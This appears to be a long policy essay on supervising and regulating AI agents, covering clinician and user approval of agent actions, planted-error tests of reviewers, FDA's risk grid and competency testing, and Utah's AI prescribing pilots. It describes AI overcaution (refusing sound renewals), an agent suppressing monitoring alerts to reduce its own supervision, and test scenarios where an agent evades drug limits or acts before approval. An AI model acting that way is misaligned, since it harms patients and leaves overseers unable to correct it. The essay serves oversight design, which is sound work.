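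The trial compared two complete workflows, so it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports on this more directly. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at its chosen threshold and the second readers' skepticism did not make up for them. A trial of the whole arrangement is therefore better evidence for a regulator than a measurement of the reviewers alone, but few developers of agents will run one with 100,000 people.

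### How people approve an agent's actions

When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, its user is in much the same position as a doctor facing an alert. Either can get on with the work in one click, the doctor by dismissing the warning and the user by approving the command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence about whether users catch errors.

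To test human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one ordinary request on screen with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. They refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more requests.

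The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. Human review therefore added almost no protection beyond the automated check in this test, although a regulator might assume that a human reviewer provides a second, independent layer.

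Many users have stopped reviewing. Nearly half of those who run Claude Code from the command line have written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the rival coding tool Cursor, likewise write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

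Some experienced users supervise agents by watching and interrupting them instead of approving each action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. This approach is reasonable when the work can be undone, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that gives drugs or sends payments.

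People also seem more willing to push back on larger questions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. Users who reject that many are presumably reading them, but many of the rejections may be about taste rather than danger, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans to see whether users would reject them.

### What a real review needs

Time is the easiest condition to check. The doctors in the sepsis experiment had about seven minutes per patient. At that pace, someone with 100 requests a day would need almost 12 hours to review them. Simple requests take less time, but a regulator can still divide a reviewer's working hours by the number of requests and see whether the time per request is plausible.

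The reviewer has to be competent in the task, as the mammogram experiment showed, and needs someone to consult when unsure. In the sepsis experiment, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. When those requests are counted, the junior doctors stopped or escalated at least as many unsafe recommendations as the senior doctors did.

Reviewers need to see the basis for an output, because people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. But seeing it isn't enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. Having reviewers write down their own answer first, as the sepsis doctors did, may help more. This uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it makes sense only for decisions that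 could do serious harm.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, meaning that a refusal must stop the action and must not count against them. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, warn that clinicians may be held responsible for AI actions they have no real way to verify. In their survey of 136 US prescribers, most would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system passed cases to a clinician when its confidence was low. What prescribers wanted to see on the screen also depended on why the system was unsure. They preferred a summary of the options if several treatments were reasonable, but leaned towards no recommendation if the system had seen too few similar patients, which would leave them nothing to defer to.

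Finally, the reviewer must receive few enough requests to read each one. Agents are most likely to break this condition, because they can produce requests faster than anyone can read them. Adding more approvals, an instinctive way to make agents safer, also increases the number of requests.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A regulator could require an organization that uses an agent to plant known errors among the agent's real requests and count how many the reviewers catch. Asking reviewers whether they are careful would not be enough. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

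Errors planted to test reviewers should be based on mistakes the agent has actually made, because crude errors are easy to catch and would make reviewers seem more reliable than they are. Planted errors should be rare, or reviewers will start looking for them. The software must not carry out a planted request, even if a reviewer approves it.

Suppose 50 clinicians at a hospital each approve 100 orders a day from a prescribing agent, 5,000 in all. Over ten working days the hospital plants 100 errors, one in every 500 orders, and the clinicians catch 40. Allowing for chance, the true catch rate is probably between 31% and 50%. If the agent makes a serious error in one of every 200 orders, it makes 25 a day, and at a 40% catch rate the clinicians miss about 15 of them.

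The hospital then asks for approval of only the riskiest fifth of orders, 20 per clinician per day. It repeats the test, which takes 50 days if planted errors are to stay as rare as before. This time the clinicians catch 88 of 100, for a likely range of 80% to 93%. Whether patients are safer depends on how well the hospital can tell which orders are risky:

| Arrangement | Orders reviewed per day | Real errors among them | Errors caught | Errors missed, out of 25 |
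|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review everything and catch 40% | 5,000 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| They review the riskiest fifth, which contains 80% of the errors, and catch 88% | 1,000 | 20 | about 18 | about 7 |
| They review a fifth that is no riskier than the rest and catch 88% | 1,000 | 5 | about 4 | about 21 |

Reviewing fewer orders halves the number of errors that reach patients if the sorting is good, but increases it if the sorting is useless. The regulator therefore has to plant errors among the unreviewed orders too, to check whether the sorting sends them to a clinician.

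It also has to count refusals of sound orders, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every error. If the clinicians were as cautious as the doctors in the sepsis experiment, who stopped 29% of safe recommendations, they would refuse about 284 of the 980 sound orders they review each day to catch 18 bad ones. Few hospitals would tolerate that for long, and the clinicians would soon face pressure to approve more orders.

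The number of planted errors also matters. Reviewers who catch 18 out of 20 appear to have a 90% catch rate, but the true rate could be from about 70% to 97%. A regulator that wants a rate of at least 80% should require the bottom of the range to meet that standard. Catching 88 out of 100 would just be enough. The right standard depends on how much harm a missed error could do. If the reviewers fall short of it, the regulator should treat the agent as if nobody were reviewing its actions.

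## Grading how independently an agent acts and how much harm an error does

The more harm an agent's errors would do, the more of them a reviewer must catch. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA sketched a way to consider independence and harm together. The paper places each function of a device on a grid, with one axis for what the software does and the other for the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

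### The status of the discussion paper

FDA has not committed itself to anything yet. According to the notice accompanying FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not change policy, and does not set out what evidence companies should submit in future. Innolitics points out that even RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, mistakenly called the paper draft guidance on the day it came out.

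FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for controls before sale would fit FDA's existing processes, but the ideas for controls after sale may need new powers. A senator has released a draft bill that would give FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

The 30-page paper includes 26 questions for the public. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a RAPS article on the responses.

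### How the grid works

Crowell & Moring list four positions that FDA describes on the activity axis. The lowest is non-directive information, such as a score for a patient's risk of future heart trouble. The second is information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. The third is action that a health professional supervises, and the highest is fully autonomous action. The consequences axis runs from limited to severe harm, and risk rises along both axes.

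Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, gives the fullest account of FDA's examples. Each column of this table compares a less harmful error with a more harmful one:

| Harm from a wrong output | Information that directs an action | Fully autonomous action |
|---|---|---|
| Greater | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin | Starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke |
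| Smaller | Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

A poison ivy rash usually clears up by itself, so bad advice about the cream may leave someone itching for a week, whereas bad advice about chest pain can keep a person at home during a heart attack. Antibiotics are routine for strep throat once a test has confirmed the infection, although the patient may be allergic to them. Clot-dissolving drugs given for a stroke can cause fatal bleeding, and they are especially dangerous if a bleed caused the stroke.

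Software that only gives advice can be riskier than an agent that acts by itself. Suppose an insulin app and an agent that prescribes for strep each get one case in 100 wrong. Over 10,000 cases, all 100 of the agent's errors reach patients. Patients follow three-quarters of the app's wrong advice, so 75 of its errors reach them. The app does more total harm if the average insulin error is more than a third worse than the average strep error, and the difference is probably much larger than that.

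Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. As software becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, and its wrong outputs are more likely to do harm. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong, which the activity axis leaves out. An autonomous agent that makes one error in 100,000 cases is probably safer than a supervised agent that makes one in 100, if their errors are equally serious. FDA would have to get the error rate from elsewhere, such as the competency tests it is considering.

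The difference in risk between supervised and autonomous action also depends on the supervisor. If reviewers miss most dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, a supervised agent is nearly as risky as an autonomous one.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the grid as a heuristic that by design does not settle whether software is a device, which risk class it belongs to or what evidence its maker needs. FDA has suggested that the evidence needed could increase with the risk. Covington notes that FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

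The harm an error could do is currently only loosely connected to how strictly FDA reviews a device. Insulin advice is one of FDA's high-consequence examples, yet UpDoc's app needed only an ordinary 510(k) clearance. Adding autonomy could make more difference. Two weeks before the discussion paper, FDA official Agler (2026) told developers in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that adding autonomy might turn a Class II device into one that needs premarket approval.

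### What moves a product on the grid

FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by an output's substance. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". "Most people with your symptoms go to the hospital tonight" contains neither word, but most readers would take it as advice to go. Hall Render reports that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such an output less directive. Innolitics describes FDA's position more firmly, saying that the addition does not.

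A chat can also drift from general information about diabetes to a specific dose, so FDA is considering whether to judge these products over realistic conversations rather than single answers. This makes sense, but someone has to decide which conversations are realistic. A developer will tend to imagine cooperative users, while real patients may keep asking the same question until they get a number.

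The user's knowledge also matters, because patients may be less able than clinicians to tell whether an output is reliable. FDA raises the same concern about generalists who use a tool meant for specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA links this concern to the independent-review criterion for decision-support software, though the two frameworks don't match exactly. Similarly, software that reports a value from a scan or a blood sample doesn't direct anyone to act, but its users often can't check the value, so FDA is considering placing it higher on the consequences axis.

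FDA uses one axis for both the severity of an error and the chance that it goes unnoticed. When the reader can't check a wrong blood result, the error is more likely to cause harm because nobody will notice it, but the harm is no more severe. A regulator designing a grid for agents would do better to record the user's ability to check separately, since a developer can improve that ability by showing sources or restricting the product to trained users, without making the worst error any less severe.

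FDA also counts too much caution as a harm. If 1,000 people ask an app about chest pain and 20 of them are having heart attacks, an app that sends everyone to the hospital catches all 20 but also sends 980 people who didn't need to go. Hall Render lists the harms FDA has in mind, including unnecessary care, anxiety, strain on resources and a loss of trust over time. The loss of trust is dangerous because people may start to dismiss the app's warnings, the way doctors dismiss drug alerts. A payment agent can fail in the same way by flagging so many invoices as suspected fraud that suppliers don't get paid.

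### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade agents by what remains for the user to do. Their scale has five roles, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent:

- An operator makes the plans and decisions, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over parts of the task.
- A consultant gives preferences or expert knowledge when asked, while the agent leads.
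- An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs consent.
- An observer can watch the agent and stop it, but otherwise takes no part.

The scale doesn't measure consequences. A user who lets an agent sort holiday photos and one who lets an agent trade a pension fund are both observers, although the two agents would be far apart on FDA's grid.

The five roles describe supervision more precisely, though. FDA's category of supervised action could include both a doctor who works out a dose with the agent and one who signs a hundred finished orders a day. Feng and colleagues would call the first a collaborator and the second an approver. Reviewers may perform very differently in these roles. The intensive-care doctors who had chosen their own doses caught most of the AI's dangerous ones, while Anthropic's testers, who only had to approve commands, caught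 few. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason for a regulator to use the five roles to subdivide FDA's activity axis.

Users can also change roles after buying an agent. For example, someone who turns off Claude Code's permission checks becomes an observer instead of an approver. A regulator should therefore grade an agent by the most independent setting its developer offers. If that setting is too risky for some tasks, the developer can remove it for those tasks.

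### Four tasks outside medicine

An agent that summarizes a contract gives non-directive information, so it starts at the low end of the activity axis. The harm from an error depends on the contract. The reader loses a few dollars if the summary leaves out the renewal clause in a magazine subscription, but could lose a house if it leaves out a personal guarantee in a business loan. A lawyer who also reads the contract would probably notice the omission, but many people ask for a summary to avoid reading the contract. They are in much the same position as a patient looking at a blood result. If the summary ends with "these are standard terms", many readers will take it as advice to sign.

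Paying an invoice is a supervised action if a person approves each payment and an autonomous one if not. A company can limit the harm by capping each payment at $200 and allowing only suppliers it already knows. A payment that nobody approves then belongs near the strep prescription, as an autonomous action with limited consequences. But an agent that misreads one supplier's invoices may repeat the mistake 500 times and lose $100,000. FDA's grid accounts for the harm from a wrong output but has no obvious place for the number of times the software repeats the error.

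Changing production code, which customers are already using, could belong almost anywhere on the grid. The action is supervised if an engineer properly reviews each change. A mistake might only affect the color of a button, or it might affect everyone who relies on the code that calculates wages or checks passwords. The company often can't predict which kind of change it will get, because an agent asked to fix a bug decides which files to edit. The company can make the position clearer by dividing the code into areas and allowing the agent to make unsupervised changes only where a mistake would do little harm.

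Altering a monitoring setting is the hardest of the four to place because any harm it does is indirect. Suppose staff complain about false alarms, and an agent raises the threshold at which a payment system alerts them to unusual transfers. The change moves no money, but the alert may be the only way for staff to learn about a theft or one of the agent's own mistakes. Raising the threshold can therefore leave the agent's other actions less supervised than they were when the company assessed them. A regulator should grade such a change by the worst error the monitor is meant to catch. An agent that can suppress a payment system's alerts then belongs at least as high on the consequences axis as one that makes the payments.

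### Whether reversibility and tools need their own axes

FDA's grid has no axis for reversibility, though FDA has considered reversibility elsewhere. Innolitics reports that FDA's proposed tests for agents would cover human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Agler's slides also list the risk that a machine will carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.

Severe errors in medicine are often also irreversible, as in the stroke example. The connection is weaker for office agents. Permanently deleting a spare copy of a file is irreversible but harmless, while sending $50,000 to the wrong account is serious, but the bank may be able to recover the money the same day. A grading scheme could add a third axis for reversibility, but it is simpler to define the consequence of an error as the harm that remains after people have found the error and corrected what they can.

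That definition makes timing important. Suppose a bank can recall a payment within 24 hours. A company that checks its accounts every evening can recover most wrong payments, but one that checks every Friday will usually be too late, even though its agent's developer can truthfully call the payments reversible. A regulator should accept reversibility as a reason for a lower position only if the user is likely to find and correct the error in time.

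A regulator that looks only at an agent's intended task will miss differences in the tools it can access. Suppose two agents have the same job of paying known suppliers up to $200. One uses a payment system that rejects anything larger, while the other has the password to the company's bank account and an instruction to stay under $200. The regulator would give both agents the same position on the grid.

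The regulator could instead place every agent on the existing axes twice, once for its intended task and once for the worst action its tools allow. The two positions are almost the same for the agent with the enforced limit but far apart for the agent with the password, because the company is relying on that agent to follow an instruction. Its developer could either take away the password or meet the requirements for the higher position. This gives developers a reason to connect fewer tools.

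Long tasks are harder to fit into the grid. According to Hall Render, FDA has asked how chains of related actions should affect its standards for agents, but Covington notes that FDA does not propose a separate framework for them. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and has a 1% chance of making an error at each. If the errors are independent, the agent has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of getting every step right, so nearly one task in five contains an error. In practice, one error often leads to others. A regulator should therefore grade the whole task, and all the repetitions of it that could go wrong before anyone notices, as well as the individual steps.

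### Objections in the comments

Commenters gave FDA widely varying advice. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight, which the grid aims to provide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supported the two axes but raised several objections. Most of these objections would apply equally to a grid for agents.

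The Chamber's main complaint is that companies and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device. It agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, but points out that companies also need to know what does. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. This is a fair request, because two sensible people could easily place the contract summary differently. FDA could answer much of the complaint with examples, as it did in its guidance on decision-support software. It could then give 30 product descriptions to reviewers and developers separately and publish how often they chose the same position. If they often disagreed, FDA would know where the criteria needed work.

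The Chamber also fears sharp steps between categories, where a small difference in how someone describes a device greatly changes what its maker has to do. It wants requirements to rise in proportion to risk. FDA has not yet attached requirements to the grid, so it can still avoid most of these steps. The number of test cases, for example, can rise gradually. But a company either needs permission or doesn't, so at least one step will remain. The regulator can put that step at a change that matters in practice, such as the point where software begins to act without a person's decision.

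The Chamber argues that sharp steps would encourage companies to design around category boundaries instead of actual risk. They surely would, and the objective criteria that the Chamber wants could make this easier, because a company can design more precisely around a clear boundary. Some of this is good for safety, since a company that caps its agent's payments to get a lower position also limits the damage. The regulator should worry about changes that lower the position but not the risk, such as an approval button that nobody has time to use. It should treat these changes with the skepticism that FDA applies to disclaimers, and it could plant errors to test whether an approval step deserves any credit.

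The Chamber objects to presuming that a product is riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a later appointment with one that recommends changing a medication immediately. These tools carry different risks, but the grid already separates them by directiveness and consequence. That leaves the patient's ability to notice a wrong answer. It seems reasonable to assume, until the developer shows otherwise, that untrained users can't check an output. The same assumption would suit consumer agents.

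The Chamber also wants the consequences axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care. The activity axis already counts supervision, so a product could get credit twice for the same reviewer. FDA's treatment of measurements has a similar flaw. A separate record of who can check the output, and how well, would improve both.

The Chamber also objects on legal grounds to the grid becoming a new classification system by default, because the statute and existing rules already determine a device's class and its route to market. FDA can reply that it could use the grid to decide how much evidence to ask for within a class, without changing the class. But the Chamber's worry has some basis, since Wilson Sonsini thinks the grid probably offers insight into FDA's current thinking on classification. A new regulator of agents would have no existing classes to preserve,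 so it could give its grid legal force openly, through a rule open to public comment.

Hospitals and doctors were concerned instead with who would be responsible for these products. Provider groups told FDA that developers should be, because they are best equipped to evaluate the products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is persuasive for faults in the model, which a hospital usually can't inspect. But a developer doesn't decide how many of an agent's requests a nurse has to review in a shift. An agent that is supervised in a well-staffed hospital may be effectively autonomous in a short-staffed one. A developer that claims that its agent is supervised should therefore have to state the largest workload at which reviewers still catch enough errors, and a hospital that exceeds that workload should be responsible for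 the result.

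## Testing an agent before release and loosening supervision in stages

FDA's grid could help a regulator decide how much evidence an agent needs, but the regulator also has to decide what kind to accept. FDA faced this question in 2018 with IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI it allowed to work without a doctor interpreting the result.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A staff member in an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months.

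The company, IDx, tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*). IDx locked the algorithm before the trial started. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after a few hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading center graded those images without knowing the software's result.

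FDA could compare the two results for 819 people. The software found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. (The published paper adjusts for how the sites recruited some participants and gives 87.2% and 90.7%.) The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The measured sensitivity met its target, but because only 198 participants had more than mild disease, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 82% to 91%, and so may be below the target.

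FDA authorized the software only for patients at least 22 years old who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one particular camera. If the photographs were too poor, the software gave no result. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, carried malpractice insurance and accepted liability for the software's diagnostic errors. Accepting liability gives a company a reason to keep the use narrow, because the company pays when the software fails on kinds of patients it was never tested on.

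FDA has since cleared similar products, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and Medicare pays for this kind of exam. Autonomy can get more patients examined. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI exam on the spot or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI exam completed it, compared with 22% of those referred. With a gap that large, an AI exam that misses an eighth of the disease can still find far more of it than a perfect specialist exam, because most patients skip the specialist exam.

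FDA cleared the later products through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an earlier one. Kim (2026) argues that this standard of substantial equivalence does not suit machine learning. One reason to agree is that two programs can have the same purpose and average accuracy but fail on different people. If both find 87 of 100 cases, the older program's 13 misses might be spread evenly across ethnic groups, while most of the newer program's misses are in a single group. The eye products are a weak example because FDA requires clinical data for them and their makers ran their own trials. The argument is stronger where the comparison replaces a clinical study, as it did for UpDoc's insulin app.

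### Why open-ended inputs need more than one trial

IDx-DR takes one kind of input and answers one question, but a prescribing agent has to deal with whatever patients type. If it asks ten questions with five possible answers each, there are nearly ten million combinations of answers, without counting differences in how patients phrase them. FDA says in its discussion paper that the range of inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

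The size of the range is only part of the problem. A random sample of 819 real conversations would give a decent estimate of an agent's average error rate, just as pollsters learn a lot about millions of voters from a thousand of them. But the sample could easily miss a rare and dangerous error, and a developer would learn little from it about patients who use the agent differently from those in the sample. Before release, the developer also has no real users to sample from.

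*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, describes further difficulties with testing agents. An agent can take different steps from the same starting point, so passing a test once proves little. If an agent makes a dangerous choice in one run out of 20, it has a 95% chance of passing a single run and a 60% chance of passing ten in a row. Failures also come from how a model, its memory and its tools work together, even when each part passes its own tests. Some requirements are hard to write down. A nurse can reasonably be told to "escalate appropriately", but a tester needs to know which cases count as appropriate.

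Research is also thinnest on the question that matters most for staged release, which is whether evidence stays valid over time. Mirto and colleagues classed only 14 of the 262 papers as mainly about this, compared with 105 mainly about how agents behave.

### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

Examiners test medical students on a sample of knowledge and skills, not on every patient they might meet. Supervisors then watch the new doctors work and gradually give them more freedom. FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI that borrows from this system. Innolitics lists the proposals that FDA cites: Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026). According to Eglovitch, FDA describes two recent studies as finding generative AI too broad, adaptive and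 opaque for current device rules. The studies propose licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

FDA's version starts with benchmarking, or running the software through large numbers of standard tests outside patient care. The paper proposes ten elements, and the developer would use those that suit the product's purpose and risk. The table gives an example of a failure that each element might catch.

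| Group | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Reassures a patient whose chest pain is getting worse |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | An acne app recommends an antidepressant after the user pleads with it |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Gives a confident answer from an outdated guideline |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Misses a well-known drug interaction |
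| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Settles on a diagnosis without asking about fever |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Treats a weight in pounds as kilograms |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Explains a dose in terms the patient can't follow |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Changes its advice when the user rewords the question |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Misunderstands patients with certain accents |
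| Agentic | Carrying out multi-step tasks | Orders a drug after the allergy check has failed |

Too much caution counts as a failure, as it does on the grid, so a developer can't pass the safety elements by making the software turn everyone away.

The agentic element covers three abilities: planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has gone wrong, and stopping for a person before an irreversible action. A tester could examine all three by running the sepsis agent on a simulated ward. To test planning, the tester might allow only certain antibiotics and see whether the agent looks for a way to order others. To test whether it notices tool errors, the tester could make the pharmacy system time out, or return the allergies of another patient with the same surname. To test whether it stops for a person, the tester could leave the doctor's approval pending while the simulated patient gets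 worse, and see whether the agent waits, calls someone else or gives the drug anyway.

The tester has to read the full record of each run, because the result can be right by luck. An agent that ignores a failed allergy check will still choose a safe drug for most patients. A regulator should also want separate scores for the three abilities, because a single agentic score might hide that an agent plans very well but never notices a broken tool.

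The FDA would test the finished product as users receive it, so a developer couldn't rely on the underlying foundation model's scores. This matters especially for agents, since connecting one more tool can create a new way to fail.

FDA also wants developers to choose their methods and passing scores in advance, and to use graders independent of both the developer and the company that made the model. Public tests are a problem because their questions may have been in the model's training data. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA is considering whether outside organizations could maintain test sets and run some of the assessments. A secret test set held by an independent body would be harder to train on.

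Another language model could do some of the grading if it met the same standard of independence. Innolitics, which wants FDA to accept such graders, suggests having people grade 1,000 reports, then training a model on their decisions to grade the other 9,000. That would save a lot of money. But a grader built on similar data to the agent may miss similar errors, so people should keep grading a random share of the answers, including ones the model passed.

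### From old records to live trials

Benchmarks can't show how software will fit into a busy clinic, so FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the software on information from past patients.
2. In shadow deployment, the software runs alongside real care, but the staff don't see its output.
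3. Trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school exams.
4. Clinicians judge the software's work on real cases, in some studies without knowing whether a person or the software did it.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial, researchers follow patients while the software is in use.

FDA would not require a prospective study for every product.

Shadow deployment suits a risk score better than an agent, because the score is complete once the software has calculated it. If the sepsis agent decides to order a lactate test but the hospital's doctors don't, the agent never gets the result it needs for its next step, and the tester has to invent one or stop the test. Shadow deployment therefore tests an agent's first decision well and its later ones poorly. A simulation can cover the later steps, but its quality depends on how well its designers understand the ward.

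When an output has no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The median is a lower standard than it may sound, since half of all clinicians are better. It may still be good enough for a patient who would otherwise see nobody, as the eye exams showed. But a flaw in widely used software can affect everyone with the same condition, which is many more people than one doctor's bad habit would affect.

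Lenz thinks the five methods are reasonable and have precedents, but points out that FDA doesn't explain how to describe what software must do when its outputs vary and it may keep changing. Device makers normally derive their passing scores from such a description. Lenz is right that the description should come first, because without one a developer may set the passing score at whatever the software already achieves.

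### Whether a high score means competence

When a doctor passes a licensing exam, people infer that the doctor can handle many things the exam didn't cover. This is reasonable because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain how to treat sepsis will almost certainly notice that a chart belongs to another patient. Nobody has established that this is true of language models, and a model with excellent exam results might well miss the wrong chart. Calling the software "competent" encourages users to assume it has abilities that the tests didn't measure.

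The comparison with licensing may also cause legal trouble. Some legal experts worry about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors to practice medicine in general, whereas FDA authorizes a product for its intended use.

The tests are still worth keeping because they are much better than comparing an agent with an old insulin calculator. FDA could avoid most of the problem by publishing a score for each task and condition it tested, without making a general statement about competence. It should also set a minimum score for each element, because a 94% average would look impressive on a label even if the agent scored 100% on nine elements and 40% on the agentic one.

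### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying something close to supervised practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax a state rule for one AI product for a limited time. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to do this. Federal device law still applies.

The first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient answers questions, and the system checks for problems such as drug interactions. If a renewal seems appropriate, the system is eventually meant to send it straight to the pharmacy for a $4 fee. TechTarget reports that the system is not allowed to start new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances, so a licensed professional has already chosen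 every drug it renews.

Published accounts of the stages differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's article, says physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Checking 250 renewals in each class would be a useful test of each class, but if only 250 patients were spread over 190 drugs, physicians would see just one or two cases of a typical drug.

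Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing the AI's work in the first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. One of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of those decisions too cautious.

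The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might have objected to some that the first had approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well help patients who can't easily see a doctor. But the tuned system would approve some cases that the tested one sent to a physician, and the existing results provide the least evidence about its safety in those cases.

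The state medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of concern. The board wanted the pilot suspended immediately. Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), kept the pilot running, and later set up a joint working group with the board. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, raised two other problems. The contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a prescribing error injures someone, and once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to make large changes to it with less scrutiny than it got at the start.

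The next pilot goes further. Nolla Health's AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
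3. After the 500th patient, a physician checks a sample every week.

Acne is a sensible place to try this. The wrong cream may irritate the skin or waste a few months, but it will rarely do lasting damage. Unlike Doctronic's AI, though, this one has to recognize the condition, and no doctor has already chosen the drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), addresses some of the problems Mello saw in the Doctronic pilot. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs; IDx similarly accepted liability for its diagnoses. Nolla can offer only the services in its proposal, and all parties must sign a written amendment to change the proposal. The agreement lasts 12 months from launch and, under its terms, is not a state endorsement.

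### What a run without errors proves

Even if the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the AI's true error rate could be above zero, because an AI that makes occasional errors will sometimes get through 100 cases without one.

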